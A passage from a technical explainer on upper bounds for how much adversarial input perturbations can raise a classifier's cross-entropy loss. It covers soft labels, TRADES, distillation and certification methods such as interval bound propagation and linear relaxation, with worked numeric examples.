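when we set the lemma's free multiplier to 1. If X takes the value a_k with probability p_k, the left side is Σ_k p_k exp(a_k). Its logarithm is the loss increase, and the mean of X is the first-order term. Therefore

loss increase ≤ ⟨p − e_y, δ⟩ + (max δ − min δ)²/8

Along the straight path, the slope of the loss increases at a rate equal to the variance of the logit changes, which is at most (max δ − min δ)²/4. Adding up the extra slope over the path multiplies this limit by ½, which gives the divisor 8.

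The Hoeffding term, (max δ − min δ)²/8, is never larger than the Euclidean term, ¼‖δ‖₂², because (max δ − min δ)² ≤ 2[(max δ)² + (min δ)²] ≤ 2‖δ‖₂². The two terms are equal only if the largest and smallest changes are equal in size and opposite in sign, and all other changes are zero. In the example, the Hoeffding bound is 0.146 + 6.25/8 = 0.927.

A similar bound uses the ℓ∞ norm. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) notes that log-sum-exp is 1-smooth in that norm, which gives a second-order term of ½‖δ‖∞². The range of the changes is at most 2‖δ‖∞, so the Hoeffding term is also never larger than this term. Here the ℓ∞ bound is 1.271.

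Even the Hoeffding bound is about twice the true rise, and the proof of the lemma shows where most of the excess comes from. The proof in *Improved Hoeffding's Lemma and Hoeffding's Tail Bounds* (2020) first replaces the exponential curve between the smallest and largest values with a straight line, or chord. In our example, the a_k lie between 0 and 2.5 and average 0.146. Let λ be the position of the average within that range, 0.146/2.5 = 0.058. The chord then gives

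loss increase ≤ log(1 − λ + λ exp(2.5)) = 0.502

The chord bound has the same form as the refined bound, with λ in place of 1 − p_y, which is 0.064. If no rival class's logit falls relative to the true class's, λ is at most 1 − p_y, so the chord bound is at least as tight. It requires the average a_k as well as the largest.

The second step of the proof replaces the logarithm with a quadratic that is valid for every λ, which raises the bound from 0.502 to 0.927. The quadratic has to allow for λ = ½, where the curvature is greatest, but confident predictions usually have λ near 0. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) describes how Kearns and Saul, and later Berend and Kontorovich, reduced this slack. The Kearns–Saul inequality replaces the factor 1/8 with (1 − 2λ) / (4 log((1 − λ)/λ)). For λ = 0.058, the factor is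 0.079 and the bound falls to 0.642.

### The bounds on one example

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True increase | log Σ_k p_k exp(a_k) | 0.469 |
| Chord bound | log(1 − λ + λ exp(A)) | 0.502 |
| Refined bound | log(p_y + (1 − p_y) exp(A)) | 0.538 |
| Kearns–Saul bound | first-order term + 0.079 (max δ − min δ)² | 0.642 |
| Hoeffding bound | first-order term + (max δ − min δ)²/8 | 0.927 |
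| Quadratic bound | first-order term + ¼‖δ‖₂² | 0.968 |
| Maximum bound | max(0, A) | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 norm bound | √2‖δ‖₂ | 2.565 |
| ℓ∞ norm bound | 2‖δ‖∞ | 3.0 |

This order doesn't hold for every perturbation. The quadratic and Hoeffding bounds grow with the square of the change, but the loss eventually grows only in proportion to the change. The next table multiplies δ in the example by different factors.

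| Multiple of δ | True increase | Refined | Hoeffding | Quadratic | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.538 | 0.927 | 0.968 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 4.76 | 7.47 | 7.84 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 21.93 | 22.25 | 79.58 | 83.71 | 25 |

The maximum bound becomes tighter than the quadratic bound when A reaches about 7.2, and tighter than the Hoeffding bound when A reaches about 7.5. More generally, if no rival class's logit falls relative to the true class's, the first-order term is at most (1 − p_y)A. The Hoeffding term is A²/8, so the Hoeffding bound is guaranteed to be tighter than the maximum bound when A is less than 8p_y. Once A reaches 8, neither the Hoeffding nor the quadratic bound can be tighter than the maximum bound, whatever the probabilities are. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* likewise describes its bound as effective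 for small perturbations.

The rule also explains why quadratic bounds are loose when the network is confidently wrong. In the earlier two-class case, where the logits move from (0, 5) to (0, 7), the maximum bound of 2 is almost equal to the true rise. The Hoeffding bound (2.49) and the quadratic bound (2.99) are looser because the first-order term already accounts for nearly the whole rise.

If some rivals fall, the range of δ can be much larger than A, which increases the range term in the Hoeffding bound even though those falls only reduce the loss. We can avoid this by replacing every negative a_k with 0 before applying the lemma. This still gives an upper bound and reduces the range to max(A, 0), but the first-order term may be larger.

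The refined bound can also be looser than the Hoeffding bound when the wrong class whose logit rises most has very little probability. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the first is the true class, and only the third class's logit changes, rising by 1. The loss rises by 0.0017. The Hoeffding bound is 0.126, while the refined bound is 0.620 because it applies the third class's rise of 1 to both wrong classes.

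### What happens with a very large number of classes

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The hard label is the next token in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bounds can differ by factors of thousands.

The table compares two artificial cases, both with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a true token that starts with probability 0.5. In the first, the logit of one rival token with a starting probability of one in a million rises by 5, and no other logit changes. In the second, every logit changes by 0.1. The logits of the true token and half the vocabulary fall, while those of the other half rise. The rivals whose logits rise start with a combined probability of 0.25.

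| Quantity | One rare token gains 5 | Every logit moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True increase | 0.00015 | 0.054 |
| Refined bound | 4.31 | 0.105 |
| Hoeffding bound | 3.13 | 0.055 |
| Quadratic bound | 6.25 | 250 |
| Maximum bound | 5 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 norm bound | 7.07 | 44.7 |
| ℓ∞ norm bound | 10 | 0.2 |

In the second case, the two bounds that use the Euclidean norm are useless. Each token's small change adds to ‖δ‖₂², so the norm grows with the square root of the vocabulary size and the quadratic term grows linearly with vocabulary size. The other bounds depend on the largest changes, not on how many logits change. When *DV-Lens* applies its lemma to the increase in loss from simplifying a language model's weights, it also measures the leftover logit changes in the ℓ∞ norm.

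A large vocabulary can still raise the maximum bound indirectly, because with more tokens, an unusually large gain in one of them is more likely. If the logit changes are independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the expected largest change is at most σ√(2 log K). This limit is 2.1σ for ten classes and 4.8σ for 100,000. By comparison, √2‖δ‖₂ is about 447σ for 100,000 classes.

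More seriously, the first case shows that a token the model would almost never choose can determine every bound in the table, even though its gain hardly affects the loss. The maximum bound can exceed the true rise by nearly −log p_k, where k is the token that gains most. If all K tokens start with equal probability, this limit is log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 11.5 for 100,000. It is larger if k starts with a lower probability than that. The refined bound helps little here because it applies the largest gain to the rivals' entire combined probability of 0.5.

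One remedy is to divide the rivals into groups and use a separate maximum for each. If group G has total clean probability P_G and its largest a_k is A_G, then

loss increase ≤ log(p_y + Σ_G P_G exp(A_G))

This reduces to the refined bound when all the rivals are in one group, and to the exact formula when each rival has its own group. In the first example, putting the rare token in one group and all the other rivals in another is enough to give the exact rise of 0.00015.

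## What changes when the label is soft?

With a soft label q, no single logit can serve as the reference. Each log p_k in the cross-entropy −Σ_k q_k log p_k equals z_k − LSE(z), and the q_k add up to 1, so

loss = LSE(z) − Σ_k q_k z_k

As before, δ_k is the change in class k's logit. A perturbation raises the first term by log Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k) and the sum in the second by Σ_j q_j δ_j. Moving the second change inside the exponential gives an exact formula:

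loss increase = log Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k − Σ_j q_j δ_j)

This is again the logarithm of a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest exponent:

loss increase ≤ max_k δ_k − Σ_j q_j δ_j

With a hard label, q_y = 1 and the sum over j is δ_y, so the exponents become δ_k − δ_y = a_k and we recover the maximum bound. A soft label replaces the change in the true class's logit with the average change over all classes, weighted by the label. This average cannot exceed the largest change, so the soft-label bound is never negative.

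We can also write the soft-label increase as the hard-label increase minus Σ_j q_j a_j. The bound shifts by the same amount, so the gap between the bound and the true increase doesn't depend on the label. The table shows this for the three-class example, where the logits move from (4, 1, 0) to (2.5, 2, 0.2).

| Label | q | Σ_j q_j δ_j | Loss increase | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | (1, 0, 0) | −1.5 | 0.469 | 2.5 |
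| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | −1.36 | 0.329 | 2.36 |
| Clean prediction | (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | −1.354 | 0.323 | 2.354 |
| Uniform | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | −0.1 | −0.931 | 1.1 |

The gap is 2.031 in every row. Under the uniform label the loss falls, because the perturbation makes the probabilities more even.

### Label smoothing

Suppose there are ten classes and label smoothing shares α = 0.1 equally among all of them. The true class then has weight 0.91 and every other class has 0.01. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label, and its value there is the label's entropy:

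−0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500

No network can get below 0.500, however accurate it is.

A low enough loss still guarantees that the true class has more than half the probability. To find the limit, we fix p_y = t and look for the lowest possible loss. The other nine classes share 1 − t, and because the logarithm is concave, the loss is lowest when they share it equally:

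lowest loss = −0.91 log t − 0.09 log((1 − t)/9)

This expression decreases as t rises towards 0.91, so if t is at most ½, the loss is at least the expression's value at t = ½, which is log 2 + 0.09 log 9 = 0.891. Any loss under 0.891 therefore means that p_y is above ½. With a hard label, the limit is log 2 = 0.693. The smoothed limit is higher, but it is only 0.391 above the minimum loss.

If we only need the prediction to be correct, we can allow a higher loss. When the prediction is wrong or tied, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class. The smoothed loss is then lowest when those two classes have probability 0.46 each and the other eight have 0.01 each, which gives 1.083. A smoothed loss below 1.083 therefore proves that the prediction is correct, though the true class may have less than half the probability. With a hard label, the limit is log 2 both for guaranteeing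 a correct prediction and for guaranteeing that the true class has more than half the probability.

The converse also fails under smoothing. A hard-label loss is below log 2 exactly when p_y is above ½, but a smoothed loss can be high because the network is too confident in the right answer. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the smoothed loss as the hard-label loss plus α/K times the sum of the gaps between the true class's logit and each rival's. If the true class's logit is 10 above each of its nine rivals', the true class has 99.96% of the probability and the hard-label loss is 0.0004. The extra term is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, so the smoothed loss is 0.900, which is above the 0.891 threshold.

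A perturbation can therefore raise the smoothed loss by making a correct prediction more confident. If the true class's logit rises by another 1 in this example and nothing else changes, the smoothed loss rises by 0.0897. The soft-label bound is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, which is almost exact. The hard-label bound is 0, and the hard-label loss falls.

### When the label is the clean prediction

We can also use the network's own clean probabilities as the label, so that q = p. The earlier split of the loss increase into a first-order term and a divergence holds for any label if we replace e_y with q:

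loss increase = ⟨p − q, δ⟩ + KL(p‖p′)

When the label q equals the clean prediction p, the first term vanishes and the loss increases by exactly KL(p‖p′). This increase is never negative, because p has the lowest possible loss under this label. The bound in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* reduces to its last term, ¼‖δ‖₂², and the Hoeffding bound reduces to (max δ − min δ)²/8.

TRADES, a widely used training method, has a penalty of this kind. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines the training loss as the ordinary loss on the clean input plus a multiple of the largest cross-entropy between the clean prediction and the prediction on any allowed perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a KL divergence for the second term. The two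 versions differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. This entropy doesn't affect the choice of perturbation, but it depends on the network's weights, so training with the cross-entropy version also discourages uncertain clean predictions.

Because the penalty has no first-order term, its gradient is zero at the clean input, and an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack from the clean input plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

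The penalty doesn't use the true label, so one can also compute it on unlabelled images. But because it only compares the network's two predictions with each other, it can be tiny on an input that the network gets wrong both before and after the attack. In the earlier two-class case, the first class is the true one and the logits move from (0, 5) to (0, 7). The hard-label loss rises from 5.007 to 7.001, but KL(p‖p′) is just 0.0076, because the wrong class's probability only goes from 99.3% to 99.9%.

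This fits the purpose of the penalty, which is to reduce the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into the natural error, the share of clean inputs the network gets wrong, and the boundary error, the share it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for a perturbation to push them across it. In one of their constructed examples, a classifier that always answers "positive" has a boundary error of 0 and a natural error of ½. If it also gives the same probabilities everywhere, its KL penalty is 0 on every input, including the half it gets wrong.

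TRADES relies on the loss on the clean input, which is 5.007 in the two-class case, to correct those mistakes. The results therefore depend on how heavily the penalty is weighted against that loss. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

MART, a later method, gives misclassified inputs more weight. As *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) presents it, MART multiplies KL(p‖p′) by 1 − p_y and by a constant, set to 6 in that paper. The factor 1 − p_y is 0.064 for the clean logits (4, 1, 0) and 0.993 for the misclassified two-class input. Even so, the weighted penalty on the misclassified input is only 6 × 0.993 × 0.0076 = 0.045, because the divergence is already close to zero. MART's other term does more for such inputs because it is a classification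 loss that uses the true label on the perturbed input.

The penalty can also be small during training because the attack fails to find a bad perturbation. Li and colleagues trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One network had 24.41% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Seven of ten runs with these settings showed an accuracy gap of at least eight percentage points between PGD and an attack that doesn't use gradients. When they doubled either the batch size or the penalty's weight, none of the ten runs showed such a gap. They argue that training had made the gradients uninformative, so PGD could no longer find perturbations that changed the logits much.

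### Finite and infinite margins

In knowledge distillation, the label comes from a second network, the teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a student network to match a fixed teacher's probabilities on clean inputs when the student's own inputs are perturbed. They combine this with a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, so that verifiers can certify the student.

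Their distillation term is KL(t‖p′), where t is the teacher's clean prediction and p′ is the student's prediction on the perturbed input. It equals the soft-label cross-entropy minus the entropy of t, which the student cannot affect. The gradient with respect to the student's logit for class i is therefore p′_i − t_i, and the term is lowest when p′ = t. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows that each of the student's logits must then be log t_i plus a constant common to all classes. The constant cancels in any difference:

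z′_i − z′_j = log(t_i / t_j)

This is the lemma's optimal margin, which is finite because softmax gives every class a positive probability. It equals the difference between the teacher's logits for the two classes. If the teacher's clean logits are (4, 1, 0), the student's target logit gaps on the perturbed input are 3 and 4.

With a hard label, the loss is positive for any finite logits. If the true class's logit exceeds the largest other logit by m, the loss is at most log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)), where K is the number of classes. This bound approaches 0 as m grows, so a larger margin can always reduce the loss further.

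The lemma treats the logits as free variables, but a real network has limited capacity and stops training at some point. Measured logits still follow the predicted pattern. For label smoothing with ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap is log(0.91/0.01) = 4.51. Fu and colleagues reported the approximate range of the logits in networks trained with different amounts of smoothing, and the width of that range is close to the optimal gap.

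| α | Optimal gap | Width of the observed logit range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) likewise reports that smoothing pulls the gaps between the true class's logit and the others towards a constant set by α, while hard labels let the true class's logit grow far above the others and let the others differ widely from one another.

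A finite target margin doesn't make a network robust. Dividing all the logits by 20 divides every a_k and the maximum bound by 20, but doesn't change any predictions. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with α = 0.9, and it kept 74.83% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. An attack with 20 restarts from more varied starting points reduced this to 0.15%. For a network trained on adversarial examples, switching between the same two attacks reduced accuracy only from 51.24% to 49.13%.

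The distillation experiments of Melis and colleagues also show how much a student's robustness depends on training with perturbed inputs. They removed the proven bound and trained students on CIFAR-10 with soft labels alone, at radius 8/255. The teacher had 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. A student trained to match the teacher only on clean images had 0.52%, while one trained so that its predictions on perturbed images matched the teacher's on the clean originals had 41.64%.

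The teacher also has to be right. If it gives a wrong class k more probability than the true class y, log(t_y / t_k) is negative, and the distillation term trains the student towards the same mistake.

### Soft labels and robust overfitting

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed inputs that an attack has found. It often leads to robust overfitting, where accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. Soft labels can reduce this overfitting. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 and propose an explanation.

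Cross-class features are features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the "truck" logit on a picture of a car. The gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability of "truck" minus its weight in the label. With a hard label, q_k is 0 and the gradient is always positive, so training keeps pushing the "truck" logit down and eventually reduces the network's reliance on wheels. With a soft label that gives "truck" some weight, this push stops once p_k = q_k.

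To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues computed how much each feature contributes to a class's logit on adversarial examples of that class. They averaged these contributions within each class, took the cosine similarity between every two classes, and added up the positive values. In a network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, this score was 25.6 at epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%. By the last epoch, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the score fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 per pair. With distillation, neither the score nor the pattern of similarities changed much between the best and last epochs.

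The score and robust accuracy also fell together on CIFAR-100 and in a vision transformer. At a radius of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the score hardly changed. This is good evidence that the score and robust accuracy are correlated, but weaker evidence that losing shared features causes the loss of robustness, because memorising the training images could cause both.

Their theorems concern a linear three-class model with artificial data. Features have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training drops the shared features entirely once the perturbation radius exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π). Smoothing with weight β raises this threshold to ½(μ/(1 − β) − σ/√π). For μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it rises from 0.359 to 0.415. But the loss in these theorems is the largest rival logit minus the true class's logit, and "smoothing" adds a direct reward for higher rival logits. Shared features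 raise those logits, so the effect the model is meant to explain is partly built into it. With cross-entropy, the reward would stop at the finite margin.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace robust overfitting to memorised training images. On CIFAR-10, a network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images if it trained on them, and 0% if it didn't. Leaving the 10,000 hardest images out of training raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

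They then smoothed only some of the labels, giving the true class a weight of about 0.9. Robust accuracy rose when they smoothed the labels of hard images and fell when they smoothed those of normal images. The drop on normal images counts more against uniform smoothing as a general remedy than against the idea that soft labels help by preserving shared features. Uniform smoothing gives "frog" as much weight as "truck" on a picture of a car, whereas a teacher can give "truck" more. Lee and colleagues propose smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

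An earlier experiment in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested whether label smoothing could offset errors in the labels that another classifier had guessed for the extra training images. Smoothing reduced robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

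## How can the bound cover every allowed perturbation?

The maximum bound compares the clean input with one perturbed input. A guarantee must cover every allowed perturbation, and there are too many to run through the network one by one. For each rival class k, we therefore need a number A_k that is at least as large as a_k under every allowed perturbation. If A is the largest A_k, the worst-case loss is at most the clean loss plus A. No valid A_k is negative, because the allowed perturbations include making no change.

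We have to derive A_k from the network's weights rather than from an attack, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the largest a_k.

### Multiplying norms layer by layer

The simplest method follows the largest possible change through the network. Suppose each input value can change by at most ε. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so its value changes by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. The largest such sum in a layer is the ∞-norm of the layer's weight matrix, ‖W‖_∞, so no unit in the first layer can change by more than ε‖W¹‖_∞.

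Next comes the activation function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the limit still holds after it. Each later layer multiplies the limit by its own ∞-norm. In the last layer, we need the change in the difference between two logits, so we subtract the true class's row of weights from class k's row and add up the absolute values of the result. This is the ℓ1 distance between the rows. For a network with L layers, the limit is

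A_k = ε · ‖W^L_k − W^L_y‖₁ · ‖W^(L−1)‖_∞ · … · ‖W¹‖_∞

*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Tsai and colleagues, gives this limit in a theorem on perturbing the input and one layer's weights together. Setting the weight perturbation to zero leaves the expression above.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes shows how it works. The weight matrices are

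W¹ = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]] and W² = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

with ReLU between them. The input is x = (2, 0), the first class is the true one, and ε = 0.1. The hidden units have the values 2 and 1, so the logits are 3 and −1, and d_2 = −4. Both rows of W¹ have absolute values that sum to 1.5. The rows of W² differ by (−3, 2), which has an ℓ1 norm of 5. The limit is therefore A_2 = 0.1 × 5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

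This network is small enough for us to find the exact answer. Neither hidden unit can change by more than 0.15, so both stay positive throughout the ball and ReLU does nothing. The logit difference is then a linear function of the input:

d_2 = −3(x_1 − 0.5x_2) + 2(0.5x_1 + x_2) = −2x_1 + 3.5x_2

The worst perturbation lowers x_1 by 0.1 and raises x_2 by 0.1, which raises d_2 by 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55.

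The limit of 0.75 is too high because it assumes that the first hidden unit falls by 0.15 while the second rises by 0.15. No single perturbation can do both, because x_1 has to decrease for the first unit to fall that far and increase for the second to rise that far.

Tsai and colleagues make a misstep in the four-layer case they use to motivate the theorem. They subtract one logit's error limit from the other's, but the result doesn't bound the change in the logit difference, because one logit may rise while the other falls. In our example, the error limits are 0.45 for the first logit and 0.30 for the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.15, but d_2 can rise by 0.55. Their next line replaces the subtraction with the distance between the rows, and the final formula is correct.

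### Why the product becomes loose with depth

The excess multiplies across layers. If each layer's norm overstates the real growth by a factor of 1.4, the product of the norms over ten layers overstates it by a factor of about 29.

We can see this in a network whose every layer has the weight matrix H = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Suppose biases keep all the units positive, so ReLU again does nothing. (Biases don't affect the limit, because they cancel when we compare two inputs.) The ∞-norm of H is 2, so for ten layers the product is 1,024. But applying H twice just doubles the input, so ten layers multiply every change by exactly 32. The product is larger because it multiplies the maximum growth of each layer, while a change that grows as much as possible in one layer grows less in the next.

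The limit also grows with layer width, because each row sum contains one term per input to the layer. Tsai and colleagues trained networks on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using four layers with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. If the weights had an average absolute size of 0.05, typical row sums in the first three layers would be about 39, 6.4 and 3.2. If corresponding weights in the last layer's rows also differed by 0.05 on average, the limit at ε = 0.1 would be about 128, which is too large to be useful for a classifier whose logits differ by ten or so.

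The product also doesn't depend on the input, so one only has to compute it once, but it can't account for units that are switched off. In the two-layer network, both hidden units are negative at x = (−2, 0) and stay negative throughout the ball. The logits therefore don't change there, but the limit is still 0.75.

### Lipschitz constants

For perturbations in the ℓ2 ball, the usual approach is to bound the movement of the whole logit vector. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the network in the Euclidean norm, so that the logits move at most L times as far as the input. Then ‖δ‖₂ ≤ Lε for every allowed perturbation. We have already seen that a_k is at most √2‖δ‖₂, so

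A_k = √2 · L · ε

Luo and colleagues derive the same factor, showing that the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 times the network's. They credit the result to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018).

The easiest way to find a valid L is again to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the two-layer network, the spectral norms are 1.118 and 2.618, so L = 2.927. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the limit is √2 × 2.927 × 0.1 = 0.414, and the exact worst change is 0.403.

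The limit is this close because W¹ is a rotation combined with a uniform stretch, so it lengthens all vectors by the same factor. If we also replace √2 times the last spectral norm with 3.606, the Euclidean distance between the two output rows, we get 0.403 exactly. The spectral norm of H is √2, so the product for the ten-layer network is 32, which is also exact.

However, bounds based on spectral norms can be just as loose. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together leave the inputs unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 100. Residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, have a similar problem. A block with Lipschitz constant 0.5 has a constant of at most 1.5 once its input is added, and the product of these bounds over 50 such blocks is about 640 million.

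Designing the layers to have Lipschitz constants of at most 1 avoids the growth. Luo and colleagues survey several ways to do this, mostly by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal. The whole network then has L = 1 at any depth, and at the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 no logit difference can rise by more than 0.71. But such networks can represent fewer functions, especially with ReLU.

For an existing network, better estimates of L take more computation. Among the methods in the survey, LipSDP solves a convex relaxation and LipMIP finds the exact constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region, but both need a lot of computation. CLEVER needs less and is often close, but it extrapolates from gradients at sampled points. Its estimate may be too low, so it can't prove that the bound covers every allowed perturbation.

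Standard transformers have no global L. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input's magnitude grows. Luo and colleagues give several bounds on this sensitivity that hold for inputs within a ball, and these bounds increase with the length of the input sequence.

### Interval propagation

We can keep a range for every unit instead of one number per layer. *Interval bound propagation* starts with a lower and an upper limit on each input value and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. For a weighted sum, the upper limit uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. ReLU is increasing, so we apply it to both limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

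In the two-layer network with ε = 0.1, the hidden units lie in [1.85, 2.15] and [0.85, 1.15]. The logit difference is −3 times the first plus 2 times the second, so its upper limit is −3 × 1.85 + 2 × 1.15 = −3.25. That gives A_2 = 0.75, the same as the norm product, because both hidden units can move equally far. But at x = (−2, 0), interval propagation gives the correct value, 0. Its bound is never looser than the norm product, provided we combine the last layer's rows before computing the range.

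Bounding the two logits separately can loosen the bound on their difference. Suppose we add 3 to the first hidden unit's weight in both logits, which changes W² to [[5, −1], [2, 1]]. This doesn't change the difference between the logits for any input. But if we first find a range for each logit, the true class's logit is at least 8.10 and the rival's is at most 5.45, so we can only conclude that d_2 ≤ −2.65. This gives A_2 = 1.35 instead of 0.75, because the separate ranges include the shared movement of the two logits, which cancels in their difference.

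Interval propagation also works when the allowed perturbations don't form a ball. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used it on text classifiers, where an attacker can replace every word with one of a few similar words. The median film review in their data had 10³¹ allowed versions, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. They represented each word as a vector and enclosed the vectors of all its allowed replacements in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes. They then propagated the boxes through the network in one pass to get an upper bound on the cross-entropy.

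The box also contains many vectors that don't belong to any allowed word, which makes the limit looser. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a layer to transform the word vectors before drawing the boxes. Training could then arrange the vectors to fill their boxes better.

The main weakness of interval propagation, as in the two-layer example, is that it ignores at every layer that the units depend on the same input. Wong and Kolter give an extreme case, a network with four hidden layers of 100 units and random weights. Over the allowed perturbations, the first logit actually lies between 1.81 and 1.85 and the second between −1.33 and −1.29. Interval propagation gives [−11.68, 13.47] and [−16.36, 11.48].

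If the first class is the true one, the worst-case loss is at most log(1 + exp(−3.10)) = 0.044, but the propagated ranges only give an upper bound of 23.2.

### Linear relaxation

We can track the shared dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of constants. Weighted sums are already linear, so only ReLU needs an approximation. Suppose we know that a unit's value h before ReLU lies between ℓ and u.

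- If ℓ ≥ 0, ReLU returns h itself.
- If u ≤ 0, ReLU returns 0.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the output is at least 0, at least h, and at most u(h − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve.

Linear relaxation introduces error only at units whose range includes both positive and negative values. The two-layer network has no such units at ε = 0.1, so the relaxation gives the exact value, 0.55.

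For an example with an error, we can raise ε to 1. The hidden units now lie in [0.5, 3.5] and [−0.5, 2.5], so the second may be on or off. Its output is at most (2.5/3)(h_2 + 0.5). Putting this into the logit difference gives

d_2 ≤ −2.17x_1 + 3.17x_2 + 0.83

The right-hand side is largest at x = (1, 1), where it equals 1.83. The clean value is −4, so A_2 = 5.83. The exact worst value of d_2 is 1.5, at the same input.

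| Limit on a_2 in the two-layer network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Interval propagation | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.55 | 5.83 |
| Exact maximum | 0.55 | 5.5 |

Finding the worst logit difference under these constraints means solving a linear program with a variable for every unit. In a large network, solving one for each rival class and each picture would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, because any feasible solution to the dual gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the tightest. They compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, much like the pass that computes gradients in training.

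The quick solution was very close to the exact solution of the linear program for a digit classifier trained to have tight limits, but much further away for random and ordinarily trained networks.

The backward pass first needs the range [ℓ, u] of every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter find these ranges with the same method, one layer at a time. This step takes the most computation because it requires a pass for every input value and another for every hidden unit whose range includes both signs. They considered the method infeasible for ImageNet. The relaxation gets looser as ε grows, because more units have ranges that include both signs.

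Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended linear relaxation to networks of almost any structure. They distinguish two ways to propagate the linear bounds. The forward method starts from the first layer and bounds every unit by linear functions of the input. The backward method starts from the output and replaces each layer's units with their bounds until the result depends only on the input. Their appendix compares both methods with interval propagation on a network with three weight layers and a single output. The last row of the table gives the true range, which we can find by checking each on–off pattern of the units.

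| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −56 | 32 |
| Forward linear bounds | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward linear bounds | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The backward method gives a tighter lower limit because terms can cancel before it replaces them with bounds. In this network, one hidden unit affects the output along two routes, with weights of −3.5 and +2 after the second ReLU is relaxed. The backward method adds these weights to get −1.5 and then bounds the unit once, while the forward method bounds each route separately.

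The backward method needs more computation as the number of outputs grows. A faster compromise is to use interval propagation for the hidden units and the backward method only for the final logit differences. With K classes, this still takes about K times as long as an ordinary pass.

### Putting the worst logit differences into the loss

All these methods give a separate A_k for each rival class. Adding the largest one to the clean loss wastes most of that information. Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter uses all of it by putting the worst value of every logit difference into the loss:

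worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k + A_k))

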